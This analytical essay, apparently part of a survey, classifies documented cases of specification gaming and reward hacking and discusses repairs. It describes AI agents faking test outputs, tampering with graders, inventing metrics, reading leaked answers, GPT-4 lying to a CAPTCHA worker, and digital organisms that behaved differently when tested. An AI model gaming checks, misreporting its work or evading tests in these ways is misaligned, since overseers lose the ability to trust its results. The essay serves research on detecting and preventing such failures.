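Nobody appears to have measured how well judges agree on the anecdotes about games, robots and evolution in the three collections. Shihab and colleagues come closest, because they studied Atari games and simulated robots, but their experts labelled new episodes, not the published cases. Their single kappa of 0.847 also doesn't separate agreement that gaming occurred from agreement on its category. The paper describes the 2,156 labelled episodes inconsistently, in one place as the set used to test how well its detectors find gaming and in another as all episodes without gaming.

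Some of the older cases would also be hard to classify using the paper's categories. The paper lists impossible scores as a sign of both "reward tampering" and "exploitation patterns" (its category for bugs in the environment), so the Q\*bert agent could go in either.

Comparing published classifications of individual cases cannot replace a test of whether judges agree. Lehman and Krakovna used different definitions for Q\*bert, so their labels could differ even if they agreed on every fact. Both also coauthored the collection by Dharna and colleagues, so it is not an independent opinion.

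A proper test of agreement would give several judges the same cases and definitions, let them choose more than one fault per case, and ask separately whether each case is gaming at all. The judges would need the original papers, because a one-line description often leaves out the deciding fact, such as how the designer worded the rule. Even then, the estimate would be imprecise because there are few recorded cases. If two judges agreed on 80 percent of the 62 entries in the 2024 copy of *Specification Gaming Examples*, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way.

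## Which categories dominate the record

The largest category varies across the record. Environment faults are the largest group in Krakovna's spreadsheet, reward faults are probably the largest in a set of 2,156 training episodes labelled by experts, and evaluator faults are the largest among language-model agents. The order can also change within a single collection depending on how cases are counted, because one experiment may supply several exploits and one heading may cover several experiments.

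### Headings and incidents

Lehman and colleagues write that the most common surprise in digital evolution is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they selected for. But their paper has slightly more headings under bugs (six) than under misspecified fitness functions (five).

Headings are a poor unit for counting cases, though, because one of the five covers the thick lens, the superimposed carbon atoms and a geology project. In the geology project, an evolutionary algorithm searched for underground layouts that would explain the echoes of controlled explosions. The resulting layouts scored very well on a standard criterion, but an expert rejected them as chaotic piles of rock that nobody with experience of seismic data could accept.

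| Unit | Misspecified fitness functions | Bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Headings | 5 | 6 |
| Incidents, leaving out exploits that followed a repair | 10 | 10 |
| All incidents | 13 | 10 |

In the same collection, bugs can therefore outnumber misspecification, trail it or tie with it. Sorting the 20 incidents in the middle row by the four faults gives nine environment faults, five reward faults and four evaluator faults. The other two are the alternating mushrooms, discussed below, and the arm with the disabled motor, which was not gaming. Environment faults lead because the heading for misspecified fitness functions also includes evaluator faults, such as the deleted answer files.

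This doesn't refute the remark by Lehman and colleagues, which reflects their experience of the whole field. Their paper is a "greatest hits" collection, so a common but dull mistake could easily be missing from it.

Dharna and colleagues have six anecdotes about flawed reward signals and six about weak environments. This is also a tie if each heading counts once, but the hide-and-seek anecdote alone contains three exploits. The agents ran away with a wall, surfed on boxes, and pushed ramps through the edge of the play area so that their opponents couldn't use them.

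By the repair test, four of the twelve anecdotes are environment faults, three are reward faults, one is an evaluator fault and one is a termination fault. Two more involve leaked information. The last is a staged safety test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep programs out. GPT-4 told the worker it had a vision impairment. This case is hard to call gaming because the researchers had suggested hiring a worker.

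Environment faults lead this group by only one case. That lead disappears if the count includes the foundation-model cases, which the collection puts in a separate section. Those cases include the NetHack Oracle, the phantom Minecraft items, the misleading comments in ACES and the failed attacks in Rainbow Teaming. All four are best classed as evaluator faults, which brings that category's total to five.

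### Coding the spreadsheet

*Specification Gaming Examples* is a better basis for a count because it has more cases and covers several kinds of learner. Krakovna's post *Specification gaming examples in AI* describes the list as an attempt to be comprehensive. It has no column for the kind of fault, so the tally below is original. It comes from a single coding of the 62 rows in the April 2024 copy, and a second judge would probably change some of them. The coding followed these rules:

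1. Choose the part of the task whose repair would correct the mistaken assumption behind the exploit and so stop similar exploits.
2. Where a fuller account of the case exists in the sources already discussed, use it in preference to the spreadsheet's short description.
3. If a row contains several exploits, choose the part that most of them have in common.
4. Use a fifth category, leaked information, if the learner succeeded through information that the intended solution would not have used.
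5. Mark a row as doubtful if another category fits nearly as well, and record that category.

| Category | Best count | Share of 62 | Clear rows | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment fault | 27 | 44% | 18 | 18–35 |
| Reward fault | 14 | 23% | 10 | 10–20 |
| Evaluator fault | 14 | 23% | 11 | 11–17 |
| Termination fault | 4 | 6% | 1 | 1–8 |
| Leaked information | 3 | 5% | 0 | 0–3 |

The low end of each range counts only the clear rows. The high end adds every doubtful row that could belong to the category. The full coding, using the spreadsheet's own titles, is:

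| Category | Clear rows | Doubtful rows, with the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Environment fault | Block moving; Ceiling; Evolved creatures (clapping, floor collisions, self-intersection, suffocation, twitching); Gripper; Half Cheetah spinning; Hide-and-seek; Indolent Cannibals; Model-based planner; Montezuma's Revenge – room; Player Disappearance; Sonic; Superweapons; Walking up walls; World Models | Aircraft landing (evaluator); Eurisko – fleet (reward); Logic gate (not gaming); Montezuma's Revenge – key (reward); Oscillator (evaluator); Pinball nudging (reward); Qbert – cliff (reward); Qbert – million (evaluator); Tic-tac-toe memory bomb (termination) |
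| Reward fault | Bicycle; Boat race; Evolved creatures (falling, pole vaulting); Lego stacking; Line following robot; Minitaur; Overkill; Running gaits; Soccer | Dying to Teleport (termination); Long legs (environment); Pancake (termination); Road Runner (termination) |
| Evaluator fault | Eurisko – authorship; Goal classifiers; Playing dumb; Program repair (sorting, files); Reward modeling (Hero, Montezuma, Pong, Private Eye); Robot hand; Text generator | Impossible superposition (environment); Roomba (reward); Wall Sensor Stack (environment) |
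| Termination fault | Tetris pass | Football (environment); Go pass (environment); Strategy game beta testing (environment) |
| Leaked information | – | CycleGAN steganography (reward); Data order – mushrooms (environment); Timing attack (environment) |

Most of the clear environment faults are bugs in simulators or games. One simulated creature was meant to cling to the ceiling for as long as possible and was scored on its average height. It used a physics bug to snap out of bounds. An agent playing *Sonic* slipped through the walls of a level to get further to the right.

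The clear reward faults, by contrast, involve no impossible behavior. A soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball stood next to it and vibrated. A robot rewarded for staying on a track avoided a bend by moving backward along a straight section. It had no reverse action, so it alternated left and right turns. A four-legged robot meant to carry a ball on its back dropped the ball into a leg joint and wiggled across the floor.

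#### The doubtful rows

The classification is doubtful for 22 of the 62 rows, often because two repairs would work equally well. In a class at the University of Texas at Austin in 1997, students' programs played five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One evolved player made moves extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include the new position, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. The organisers could have fixed this by limiting how far away a move could be, which would make it an environment fault, or by no longer counting a crash as a loss, which would make it a termination fault.

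In a football exercise, a player facing only a goalkeeper kicked the ball out of play. The goalkeeper had to throw it back in, which left the goal open. The best fix is probably to end the episode when the ball goes out, but the designer could also have let somebody else take the throw.

For other rows, the accounts conflict. In the spreadsheet, the Q\*bert agent lures its enemy off a cliff and earns enough points for an extra life, which sounds like a repeatable bonus. Lehman and colleagues describe a known bug in which the game doesn't count the agent's fall as a lost life. The coding follows their account because two of the researchers who trained the agent co-wrote it.

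These doubts barely affect which category comes first. Environment faults would still lead evaluator faults by 18 to 17 even if every doubtful row went against them. Reward faults could come first only if at least 10 of 11 particular rows changed category in their favour.

The order of the next two categories is much less certain. Reward and evaluator faults tie at 14, but several evaluator faults come from the same work. Three of the reward-model rows describe the Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, and the two program-repair rows share one source. Counting each source once per category gives 25 environment faults, 14 reward faults and 10 evaluator faults.

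### Leaked information as a fifth category

The last three rows in the table don't fit well under any of the four faults. In the mushroom case, which Lehman and colleagues also describe, researchers evolved small neural networks that had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The researchers changed the answers in every generation, so the networks could not inherit them, but food and poison always appeared in alternating order.

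The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their visual input. They chose each action by reversing their most recent reward signal, so they alternated between eating and refusing objects. Once a network had identified the first object, this strategy was right every time because the objects also alternated. It would have been right only half the time if the objects had come in random order.

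The problem was the order of the objects, which revealed the right choices. The reward was sensible because it favoured eating food and avoiding poison. The scores were accurate because the networks did choose correctly, and nothing impossible happened in the simulated world.

An evolved image classifier used timing to work out the labels from where the images were stored on a hard drive. Its labels could be correct even though it had not learned to recognise anything in the images. The evidence is thin because the source is a comment on Hacker News.

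In the third case, the learner created the channel itself. CycleGAN trains networks to convert one kind of image into another and back. Researchers used it to turn aerial photographs into street maps and then recover the photographs. A map has much less detail than a photograph, so the recovered image should have lost some. As Dharna and colleagues recount, the first network hid the detail in the map as a faint pattern that people could not see. The second network used that pattern to restore a group of black dots on a white roof, although that part of the map looked solid grey.

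Dharna and colleagues describe another possible leak in PAIRED, a method in which one program designs tasks for two agents. The program earns reward when the first agent does much better than the second, which should produce tasks that are difficult but possible. In a robotics experiment, the program could change a joint's resistance during an episode. It apparently detected which agent was acting and made the task easier for the first and harder for the second. The researchers never fully established how it distinguished them.

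A designer can test for a leak by removing the suspected information and checking whether performance drops sharply. Randomising the order of the food and poison was one such test, and it also fixed the task.

A separate category makes structural sense because one of the five functions that define a task in the Gymnasium library determines what the agent observes, and none of the four faults corresponds to that function. The category matches the function imperfectly, since no designer intended the classifier to observe the layout of a hard drive.

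The category is arguably hardly needed for the older cases. The mushroom and timing cases could be classified as missing constraints in the environment, and CycleGAN as a reward fault, since its reward could have included a condition against hidden signals. Moving these three rows would give 29 environment faults and 15 reward faults, without changing the order of the categories.

Some evaluator faults also begin with a leak. Charles Ofria's digital organisms recognised the inputs of a test that measured how fast they replicated, and stopped replicating while it ran. Making the inputs look normal did not end the gaming, but measuring replication differently did, so this case is coded as an evaluator fault.

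### A sample of training episodes

The collections consist of cases that someone thought worth reporting. Shihab and colleagues instead labelled training episodes whether or not anything interesting had happened in them. Their experts found gaming in about 459 of 2,156 episodes (21.3 percent).

| Label | Share of gaming episodes | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | 39.8% | 183 |
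| Proxy optimisation | 31.2% | 143 |
| Objective misalignment | 18.7% | 86 |
| Reward tampering, exploitation patterns and wireheading together | 10.3% | 47 |

At most about a tenth of the gaming episodes were labeled "exploitation patterns", the label for bugs in the environment, compared with 44 percent environment faults in the spreadsheet. Some of the difference may be real, because Shihab and colleagues mostly used well-known Atari games and simulated robots, and other researchers had already had years to find their worst bugs.

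The labels overlap too much to show which categories dominate. Shihab and colleagues define specification gaming as satisfying the literal reward while violating its intent, which describes nearly every case in the record. They define proxy optimisation as optimising a measure that correlates poorly with the true objective, and the boat race fits both definitions. They also give the Tetris pause as an example of specification gaming, although it is a termination fault. Under objective misalignment, they include a navigation agent that takes inefficient paths, but that agent might just be badly trained.

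The choice of tasks also affects the shares. Three of the 15 environments (Proxy Trap, Tampering Test and Alignment Challenge) were custom-built to produce gaming. Some proxy optimisation is to be expected in an experiment that includes a proxy trap.

Shihab and colleagues also ran automatic detectors on another 13,091 episodes, counting an episode as gaming if at least three of six detectors flagged it. Over the full set of 15,247 episodes, this gave a rate of 23.7 percent. They warn that this figure is circular, because the detectors being studied also supplied the labels. It therefore does not independently support the experts' 21.3 percent.

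### Language-model agents

Language-model agents often work on a computer where they can run commands, read files and edit programs. An automatic test usually decides whether they have succeeded. They therefore have many ways to mislead or alter an evaluator, but few opportunities to exploit simulated physics.

*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,632 successful exploits by three models on 331 such tasks and gives each exploit one or more of eleven labels. The last column below matches each label to the categories used for the spreadsheet.

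| Label | Exploits | What the agent did | Closest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollow implementation | 2,243 | Passed the tests with no real logic | Evaluator |
| Output spoofing | 1,071 | Made up the expected output | Evaluator |
| Constraint loophole | 849 | Met the letter of the instructions but not their intent | Reward |
| Structural extraction | 529 | Read the test's source code or the answers | Leaked information |
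| Binary hijacking | 428 | Replaced or altered system tools | Evaluator |
| Algorithmic simplification | 339 | Used a trivial method that happened to pass | Evaluator or reward |
| Mutable-input tampering | 322 | Changed shared data through a side channel | Evaluator or environment |
| Keyword gaming | 312 | Added unused code to satisfy an automatic check | Evaluator |
| Metric spoofing | 236 | Manipulated timers, counters or scores | Evaluator |
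| Security downgrading | 80 | Weakened security while reporting compliance | Evaluator or reward |
| Deceptive rationalisation | 38 | Presented the exploit as legitimate | None |

The exploits carry 6,447 labels in total, or nearly 1.8 per exploit, so the category counts overlap. Even so, hollow implementation alone appears in 62 percent of the exploits, which is enough to make evaluator faults the most common category.

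The design of the study made this result likely. Bercovich and colleagues told the agents to look for ways to pass the test without solving the task as intended, and then kept the tasks on which this worked. Despite the instruction, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task legitimately in 1,027 attempts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only 38. The counts therefore show how agents can game these tests when asked to, not how they usually behave.

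*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) comes closer to measuring ordinary behaviour. Its task instructions did not mention cheating or monitoring, and every task had an honest solution. Across 13 models, the share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

Thaman uses six categories: leaked answers, tampering, sequence manipulation, exploits of an output checker or a proxy measure, special treatment of visible tests, and attempts to disrupt the evaluation. Sequence manipulation means skipping required steps, often by inventing the files those steps should have produced. It was the most common category, at 31 percent of exploits. Leaked answers rank second in the text, at 24 percent, but tampering ranks second in a figure caption, at 19 percent. According to both passages, the top two categories make up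 over half of all exploits, which is true only if leaked answers are second.

One of Thaman's examples shows how a leak differs from an evaluator fault. OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, which would take about eight steps. Instead, it found a list of the answers in a nearby folder and copied them in two steps. The identifiers were correct, so the grader correctly recorded a success.

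In the other example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a model and report how well it performed. It read the checking program and found that it looked only for three numbers and a model file. It invented the numbers and submitted an empty file, and the automatic check credited it with work it had not done. A hidden recalculation caught the fabrication.

The leading category also varied between models. Leakage came first for models that rarely used exploits, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Sequence manipulation and tampering were the top two for o1, o3, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A benchmark with a different mix of models could easily have a different leading category overall.

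Thaman deliberately studied exploits of the evaluation process and left out broader kinds of misspecification. No category in the benchmark corresponds directly to a bad reward rule or a physics bug, so neither could have ranked as the most common.

#### The same words for different faults

*RH-Detect* sorts its combined examples under six headings. It tested detectors on 5,021 open-ended examples, which divide as follows:

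- output style gaming, such as padding an answer: 2,261;
- evaluation gaming, such as storing the expected answers in a program: 1,976;
- deception: 407;
- reward tampering: 334;
- environment exploitation: 43.

The sixth category, sycophancy, appears only among the multiple-choice examples. The counts include honest responses for comparison and mostly reflect which sources the researchers chose. For instance, they took all 334 reward tampering examples, 167 exploits and 167 honest runs, from one dataset.

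*RH-Detect* also uses "environment exploitation" differently, to mean interfering with the machinery that evaluates the agent, such as by altering a time limit or the program that runs the tests. By the repair test, most of these cases are evaluator faults. Adding the 43 examples to the physics bugs in Krakovna's spreadsheet would combine unrelated failures.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* uses four levels:

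- feature-level exploits, such as long or flattering answers;
- representation-level exploits, such as invented reasoning that ends in a correct answer;
- evaluator-level exploits of a judge's biases;
- environment-level exploits, such as rewriting tests.

The survey calls the feature level the most common but gives no count to support this. Long or flattering answers are usually evaluator faults if the designer wanted good answers and the reward model scored length or flattery as quality. They are reward faults if the rule was to please the raters. Invented reasoning can also be a reward fault, because a rule that rewards only the final answer doesn't require sound reasoning.

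| Source | Largest category | Closest category here | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bercovich and colleagues | Hollow implementation | Evaluator | Researchers asked the agents to cheat |
| Thaman | Sequence manipulation | Evaluator | The benchmark targets exploits of the evaluation |
| *RH-Detect* | Output style gaming, among open-ended examples | Evaluator or reward | The numbers depend on the choice of sources |
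| *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* | Feature-level exploits | Evaluator or reward | No count supports the ranking |

Evaluator faults therefore seem to be the most common category for agents that work with code and files. Leaks are also far more prominent among these agents than in the spreadsheet. The evidence is weaker for chatbots, where the most common category depends on whether pleasing a rater was the rule or only a way of measuring quality.

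### Why these counts are not rates

A rate needs a denominator, such as the number of tasks or training runs in which a fault could have appeared. The three collections don't have one, because nobody recorded all the experiments in which nothing unusual happened.

The record doesn't include the same share of every kind of fault. Suppose 1,000 projects have reward faults and 100 have environment faults. If researchers publish 1 percent of the reward faults and 20 percent of the environment faults, the record will contain 10 reward faults and 20 environment faults. Environment faults will then look twice as common as reward faults, though they are actually a tenth as common.

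The record is plausibly biased toward conspicuous failures. A creature that shoots into the air is funny and obviously wrong, while a slightly poor proxy may just produce a mediocre robot. Krakovna's spreadsheet, for example, does not include the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues found to rank a crash above staying parked.

Studies with a fixed set of runs can report a rate, but that rate applies only to those tasks and learners. When Thaman made the tasks harder while leaving the same exploits available, the share of runs with an exploit rose from 13.9 to 22.3 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and from 0 to 1.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.5.

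## What happens after a repair

A designer who knows which part of a task failed knows where to make the first repair. But the learner keeps searching, and it may find another loophole in the same part or elsewhere. Most anecdotes stop at the first repair, but Lehman and colleagues follow two experiments further.

### Creatures that did not jump

Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump as high as possible. The first fitness function was the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. It produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground, but occasionally it also produced tall towers that scored well without moving. If a 15 cm creature's centre of gravity is halfway up its body, a 7 cm jump raises it to about 14.5 cm, which is lower than the 15 cm centre of gravity of a uniform tower 30 cm tall.

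This was a reward fault, because the simulator measured the height correctly but the rule did not require upward movement. Letting each creature settle before scoring, as Sims had done, would not have helped, since these towers were not falling.

Krcah changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had been lowest at the start, so a motionless tower earned almost nothing. Some of the next creatures were extremely tall and appeared to jump nearly ten times better. Watching them showed that they did not jump. Each was a long thin pole with a few large blocks on top, like a head. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground, fell head first and swung the foot into the air as it turned over.

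That was a second fault in the reward. The foot really did rise, and a longer pole could lift it further. Both rules rewarded the height of a single point on the body, which a tall body can raise without leaving the ground.

The account by Lehman and colleagues ends with the somersaulting poles. A third rule could measure the height of the creature's lowest block at each moment and reward the maximum. Towers and poles would then score close to zero, because some part of them is nearly always touching the ground. A creature that used a collision bug to shoot into the air, as Sims's jumpers did, would still score well, so the next exploit might be an environment fault.

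### Organisms that passed a test

Charles Ofria of Michigan State University works with digital organisms, short programs that copy themselves. Organisms that performed certain tasks ran their code faster and so replicated faster. Ofria wanted to study robustness to harmful mutations instead, so he tried to stop replication rates from improving. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

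Replication rates stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to recognise them and stop replicating. Ofria told Discover (2005) that the organisms had learned to "play dead", although in that account they stopped processing numbers, which would also hide a fast replicator.

The first exploit came from an evaluator fault. Deleting faster mutants was the right rule for the experiment, but the test reported the wrong rate. The test also leaked information, because its fixed inputs revealed that a test was running.

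Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal ones, so organisms could no longer use the inputs to recognize the test. This helped, but replication rates still rose because some organisms now performed the tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test. In the normal environment, about half of such organisms would perform the task and replicate faster.

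This was still an evaluator fault, but the cause was now a single noisy measurement. Repeating the test would have reduced the problem without eliminating it. An organism that performs the task with probability p escapes detection in n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Ten tests would catch nearly every organism with p = 0.5, but one with p = 0.07 would still escape almost half the time.

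Comparing each mutant only with its parent probably made the problem worse, because a faster parent that went undetected set a higher limit for its offspring. If ten successive mutants went undetected and each replicated 10 percent faster than its parent, the last would replicate about 2.6 times as fast as the original.

The repair that worked was to track replication rates along each lineage and eliminate, in real time, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. Organisms no longer faced a separate test that they could detect or pass by luck, and small gains could not accumulate unnoticed.

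In both experiments, the second exploit belonged to the same category as the first. The successive exploits in hide-and-seek and the carbon model also stayed within one part of the task, though the two in StarCraft did not. Krcah and Ofria could tell from the category which part to keep working on, but not whether they had finished.

### Does closing loopholes scale?

Victoria Krakovna uses the length of the list to argue that closing loopholes one at a time does not scale and that the problem needs general solutions. Fifty loopholes seem much less obvious in hindsight than one can. She has noticed that people who hear about one case of gaming often reply that the designer can just close that loophole.

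Many of the recorded exploits ended after a single repair. Randomising the order of food and poison ended the mushroom exploit, and one bug fix stopped NERO's robots from walking up walls. After Sims patched the physics bugs, his creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the simulated physics.

Krakovna's argument from the list is mainly that loopholes are hard to foresee, and these examples don't refute it because they concern loopholes that somebody had already seen. Cases that were resolved are also more likely to be recorded. An exception is the carbon project, where the physicists stopped collaborating after their patched model produced a second impossible result.

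Patching works well when an exploit is easy to notice and does little harm before it is fixed. A robot walking up a wall in an unfinished video game meets both conditions. Krcah's poles did little harm but were easy to miss, because anyone who read only the scores would have seen a tenfold improvement. When the first exploit could do serious damage, the designer may not get a chance to correct the specification and try again.

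### Caps, combined rewards and trip wires

Some measures are meant to work even when the designer does not know where the loophole is. Amodei and colleagues list several as untested proposals. The corridor task gives an idea of which faults they would cover.

One proposal is to cap the reward. In the corridor with a repeatable bonus, direct delivery earned 11, while shuttling in and out of cell 3 before delivering earned 29. A cap of 10 per step would change nothing, because no step earns more than that. A cap of 11 per episode would remove the gain from shuttling. Without discounting, a robot that never delivered could still reach the cap by entering cell 3 eleven times, but any discounting would make direct delivery best. Amodei and colleagues also note that the designer may need to cap total reward instead of reward per step.

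The cap mainly protects against faults that let a learner collect too much reward. It would not stop the robot from shading the light detector or using the collision bug, since each earns the same 10 as a real delivery.

Another proposal is to combine several rewards, for instance by taking their average or minimum. The rewards could come from different sensors for the same quantity or be different proxies for the same goal. Like adding the scale to the corridor's light detector, combining rewards helps with evaluator faults but not with environment faults such as the collision bug.

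Amodei and colleagues warn that some bad behaviour may affect all the rewards at once. For example, taking the lower of Krcah's two scores would have stopped the motionless towers, which scored almost nothing on the second. But it would probably not have stopped the somersaulting poles, because the large head started high above the ground and the foot ended high up too.

A trip wire is a loophole that the designer plants and monitors, stopping the agent if it exploits the loophole. It can warn that an agent is willing to exploit that kind of fault, but it doesn't repair anything. The shortcuts in BAITBENCH served much the same purpose.

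*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warns that a sufficiently capable agent could recognize a trip wire and do less obvious harm elsewhere. Ofria's organisms suggest that evading a test may not take much capability. They didn't understand the test, but deleting the ones that failed it left a population that behaved differently when tested. A designer who discards every agent that touches a trip wire and keeps training the rest could produce the same result.

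### Staying close to a trusted policy

A designer can also penalise a learner for straying from a base policy, a way of behaving that the designer already trusts. The idea is that a proxy usually tracks the goal under ordinary behaviour and fails under strange behaviour. For example, a car can keep the highway's average speed high by waiting indefinitely on the ramp, but human drivers hardly ever do this.

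Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this into a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, and let χ² measure how differently the new policy distributes its time over states and actions. Then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)],

where both gains are relative to the base policy and measured in its standard deviations. Suppose r = 0.8 and the proxy rises by 1. If χ² is 1, the true reward rises by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25 and the true reward may have fallen. A strong enough penalty can therefore keep the learner from doing worse than the base policy, but it doesn't guarantee an improvement.

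They tested the penalty in five environments. Three of them, covering traffic, a pandemic and insulin, came from Pan and colleagues. In the insulin task, the true reward was now the patient's health and the proxy emphasised cost, roughly the reverse of the earlier version. In the fourth environment, a small reward model was used to train a language model, and a larger reward model supplied the "true" score. The fifth was the tomato-watering gridworld. The first three are best classed as reward faults and the other two as evaluator faults.

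The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy with no penalty | Penalty for unusual actions | Penalty for unusual states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
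| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Equivalent | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

With no penalty, the learner did worse than the base policy every time. Penalising unusual states and actions together always beat the base policy, closing about 84 percent of the gap between it and training on the true reward in the traffic task, 86 percent in the insulin task and only 11 percent in the pandemic task.

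Penalising unusual actions alone did not improve on the base policy in two environments. In the insulin task, a learner can give slightly less insulin at each step, so that every action looks normal while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

These results somewhat overstate how well the penalties would work in practice, because each figure uses the penalty strength that worked best, and a designer who cannot measure the true reward cannot choose the strength that way. The formula suggests a strength, but calculating it requires r. However, Laidlaw and colleagues found that penalties on states and actions worked over a fairly wide range of strengths.

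None of the five tasks involved a simulator bug or a badly chosen ending. The penalty might well discourage exploiting a bug that the base policy rarely triggers, but it would not protect against an exploit the base policy already uses. It would also discourage welcome surprises. For example, a Go program held close to ordinary human play would have been less likely to choose Move 37.

### Constraints on known exploits

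A designer can use constraints to forbid certain behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues object that this only moves the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints. A small experiment by Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, shows both why constraints are appealing and why this objection has force.

The agent moves around a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty. It can vacuum up one unit of dirt at a time and carry it to a bin, or cover dirt with a rug. A sensor counts the cells that do not look dirty, so its reading rises when the agent covers dirt or picks it up. The true reward counts only dirt that reaches the bin. This is an evaluator fault because the goal is to dispose of the dirt and the sensor can't detect disposal.

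In a preliminary check on 20 random layouts, a hand-written program that hid dirt averaged a reading of 24.0, and one that did not hide dirt averaged 23.9. An agent trained on the sensor reading in one fixed layout covered two units of dirt and delivered none. Osei then subtracted 2 points whenever the agent covered dirt, and another 2 if it was still carrying dirt when the episode ended. With these penalties, the final agent covered nothing and delivered two of the four units. Both trained agents ended with a reading of 23.

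The penalty was not enough by itself. The agent also needed recordings of honest cleaning, which made up half of each training batch. In an earlier version, new experience overwrote these recordings, and the agent's true performance fell back towards that of the unpenalised learner.

The paper also proves an exact relation for this grid:

rise in sensor reading = units delivered + penalised events.

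Because the agent either delivers, covers or fails to deliver each unit it deals with, it would have to deliver at least the rise in the reading minus K if a program allowed at most K penalised events. With K = 0, the reading could rise only through real disposal, though an agent that did nothing would also satisfy the limit. Osei derived this limit but did not test it, since the experiment used a fixed penalty.

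The published accounts of the two final runs contain a mistake. They give 2 = 0 + 2 for the first agent and 3 = 2 + 1 for the penalised one, but both runs start from the same layout and end with a reading of 23, so their readings must have risen by the same amount. The penalised agent covered no dirt, so the final 1 in its sum must count a unit that it picked up and did not deliver. This also conflicts with the statement that the agent never abandoned dirt.

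The proof does not depend on those figures, but it requires a complete list of exploits. The designer knew both ways of fooling the sensor and wrote a penalty for each. In a larger task, any exploit the designer missed would carry no penalty, so this approach is closer to a repair for one evaluator fault than to a general defence.

### Several repairs at once

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested the effect of repairing several weaknesses at once. Thaman applied four measures to the benchmark's environments, first separately and then together.

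| Change to the environment | Main target | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.5% |
| Randomise file names or add one-time codes | Forged intermediate files | 5.2% |
| Verify each step | Skipped work | 4.4% |
| Remove access to unnecessary files | Leaked answers | 4.1% |
| Isolate the grader and make it stricter | Tampering and weak checks | 3.8% |
| All four | All of these | 0.8% |

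If each measure had removed its share of exploits independently, the combination would have left about 1.3 percent. The actual figure was lower, perhaps because an agent blocked from one exploit often turns to another. The share of tasks completed correctly barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 percent. When the measures removed the folder from which OpenAI's o3 had copied its answers, o3 solved the task legitimately.

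This is the strongest evidence here that fault-specific repairs can work well, at least for evaluator faults and leaks. But Thaman tested existing models without training them further in the repaired environments, whereas Krcah's poles and Ofria's part-time performers appeared because evolution continued after the repair. The 0.8 percent shows how well the measures blocked exploits the models already tended to use, not what the models might learn with further training. Thaman expects diminishing returns as models find subtler exploits, and warns that the automatic rules for spotting exploits could miss new kinds.

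### Choosing the first repair

The general measures are useful additions, but none of the experiments shows that any single measure covers every fault. A designer who knows the category can start with a repair aimed at it, then retrain the learner and watch what it does. The last column below is based on only a few cases, and its entry for leaks is a guess, since randomising the food and poison ended that exploit.

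| Fault | First repair to try | Sign that it worked | Usual next failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Rewrite the rule so that it rewards the outcome itself | The old exploit scores less than the intended behaviour, and the retrained learner visibly does the task | Another loophole in the new rule, as with Krcah's poles |
| Environment | Fix the bug or enforce the missing limit | The retrained learner's behaviour also works in a second simulator or the real setting | Another bug or missing limit, as in hide-and-seek |
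| Evaluator | Measure the outcome more directly, and protect the evaluator from changes | An independent measurement agrees with the score | Behaviour that gets past the new measurement, as with Ofria's organisms |
| Termination | Make episodes equally long, or correct the value of ending early | Leaving early or stalling no longer earns more than finishing | A reward per step that still favours stalling, as when Hopper stood still |
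| Leaked information | Remove the clue or randomise it | Performance drops at first, then recovers as the learner acquires the intended skill | Reliance on a less obvious clue |
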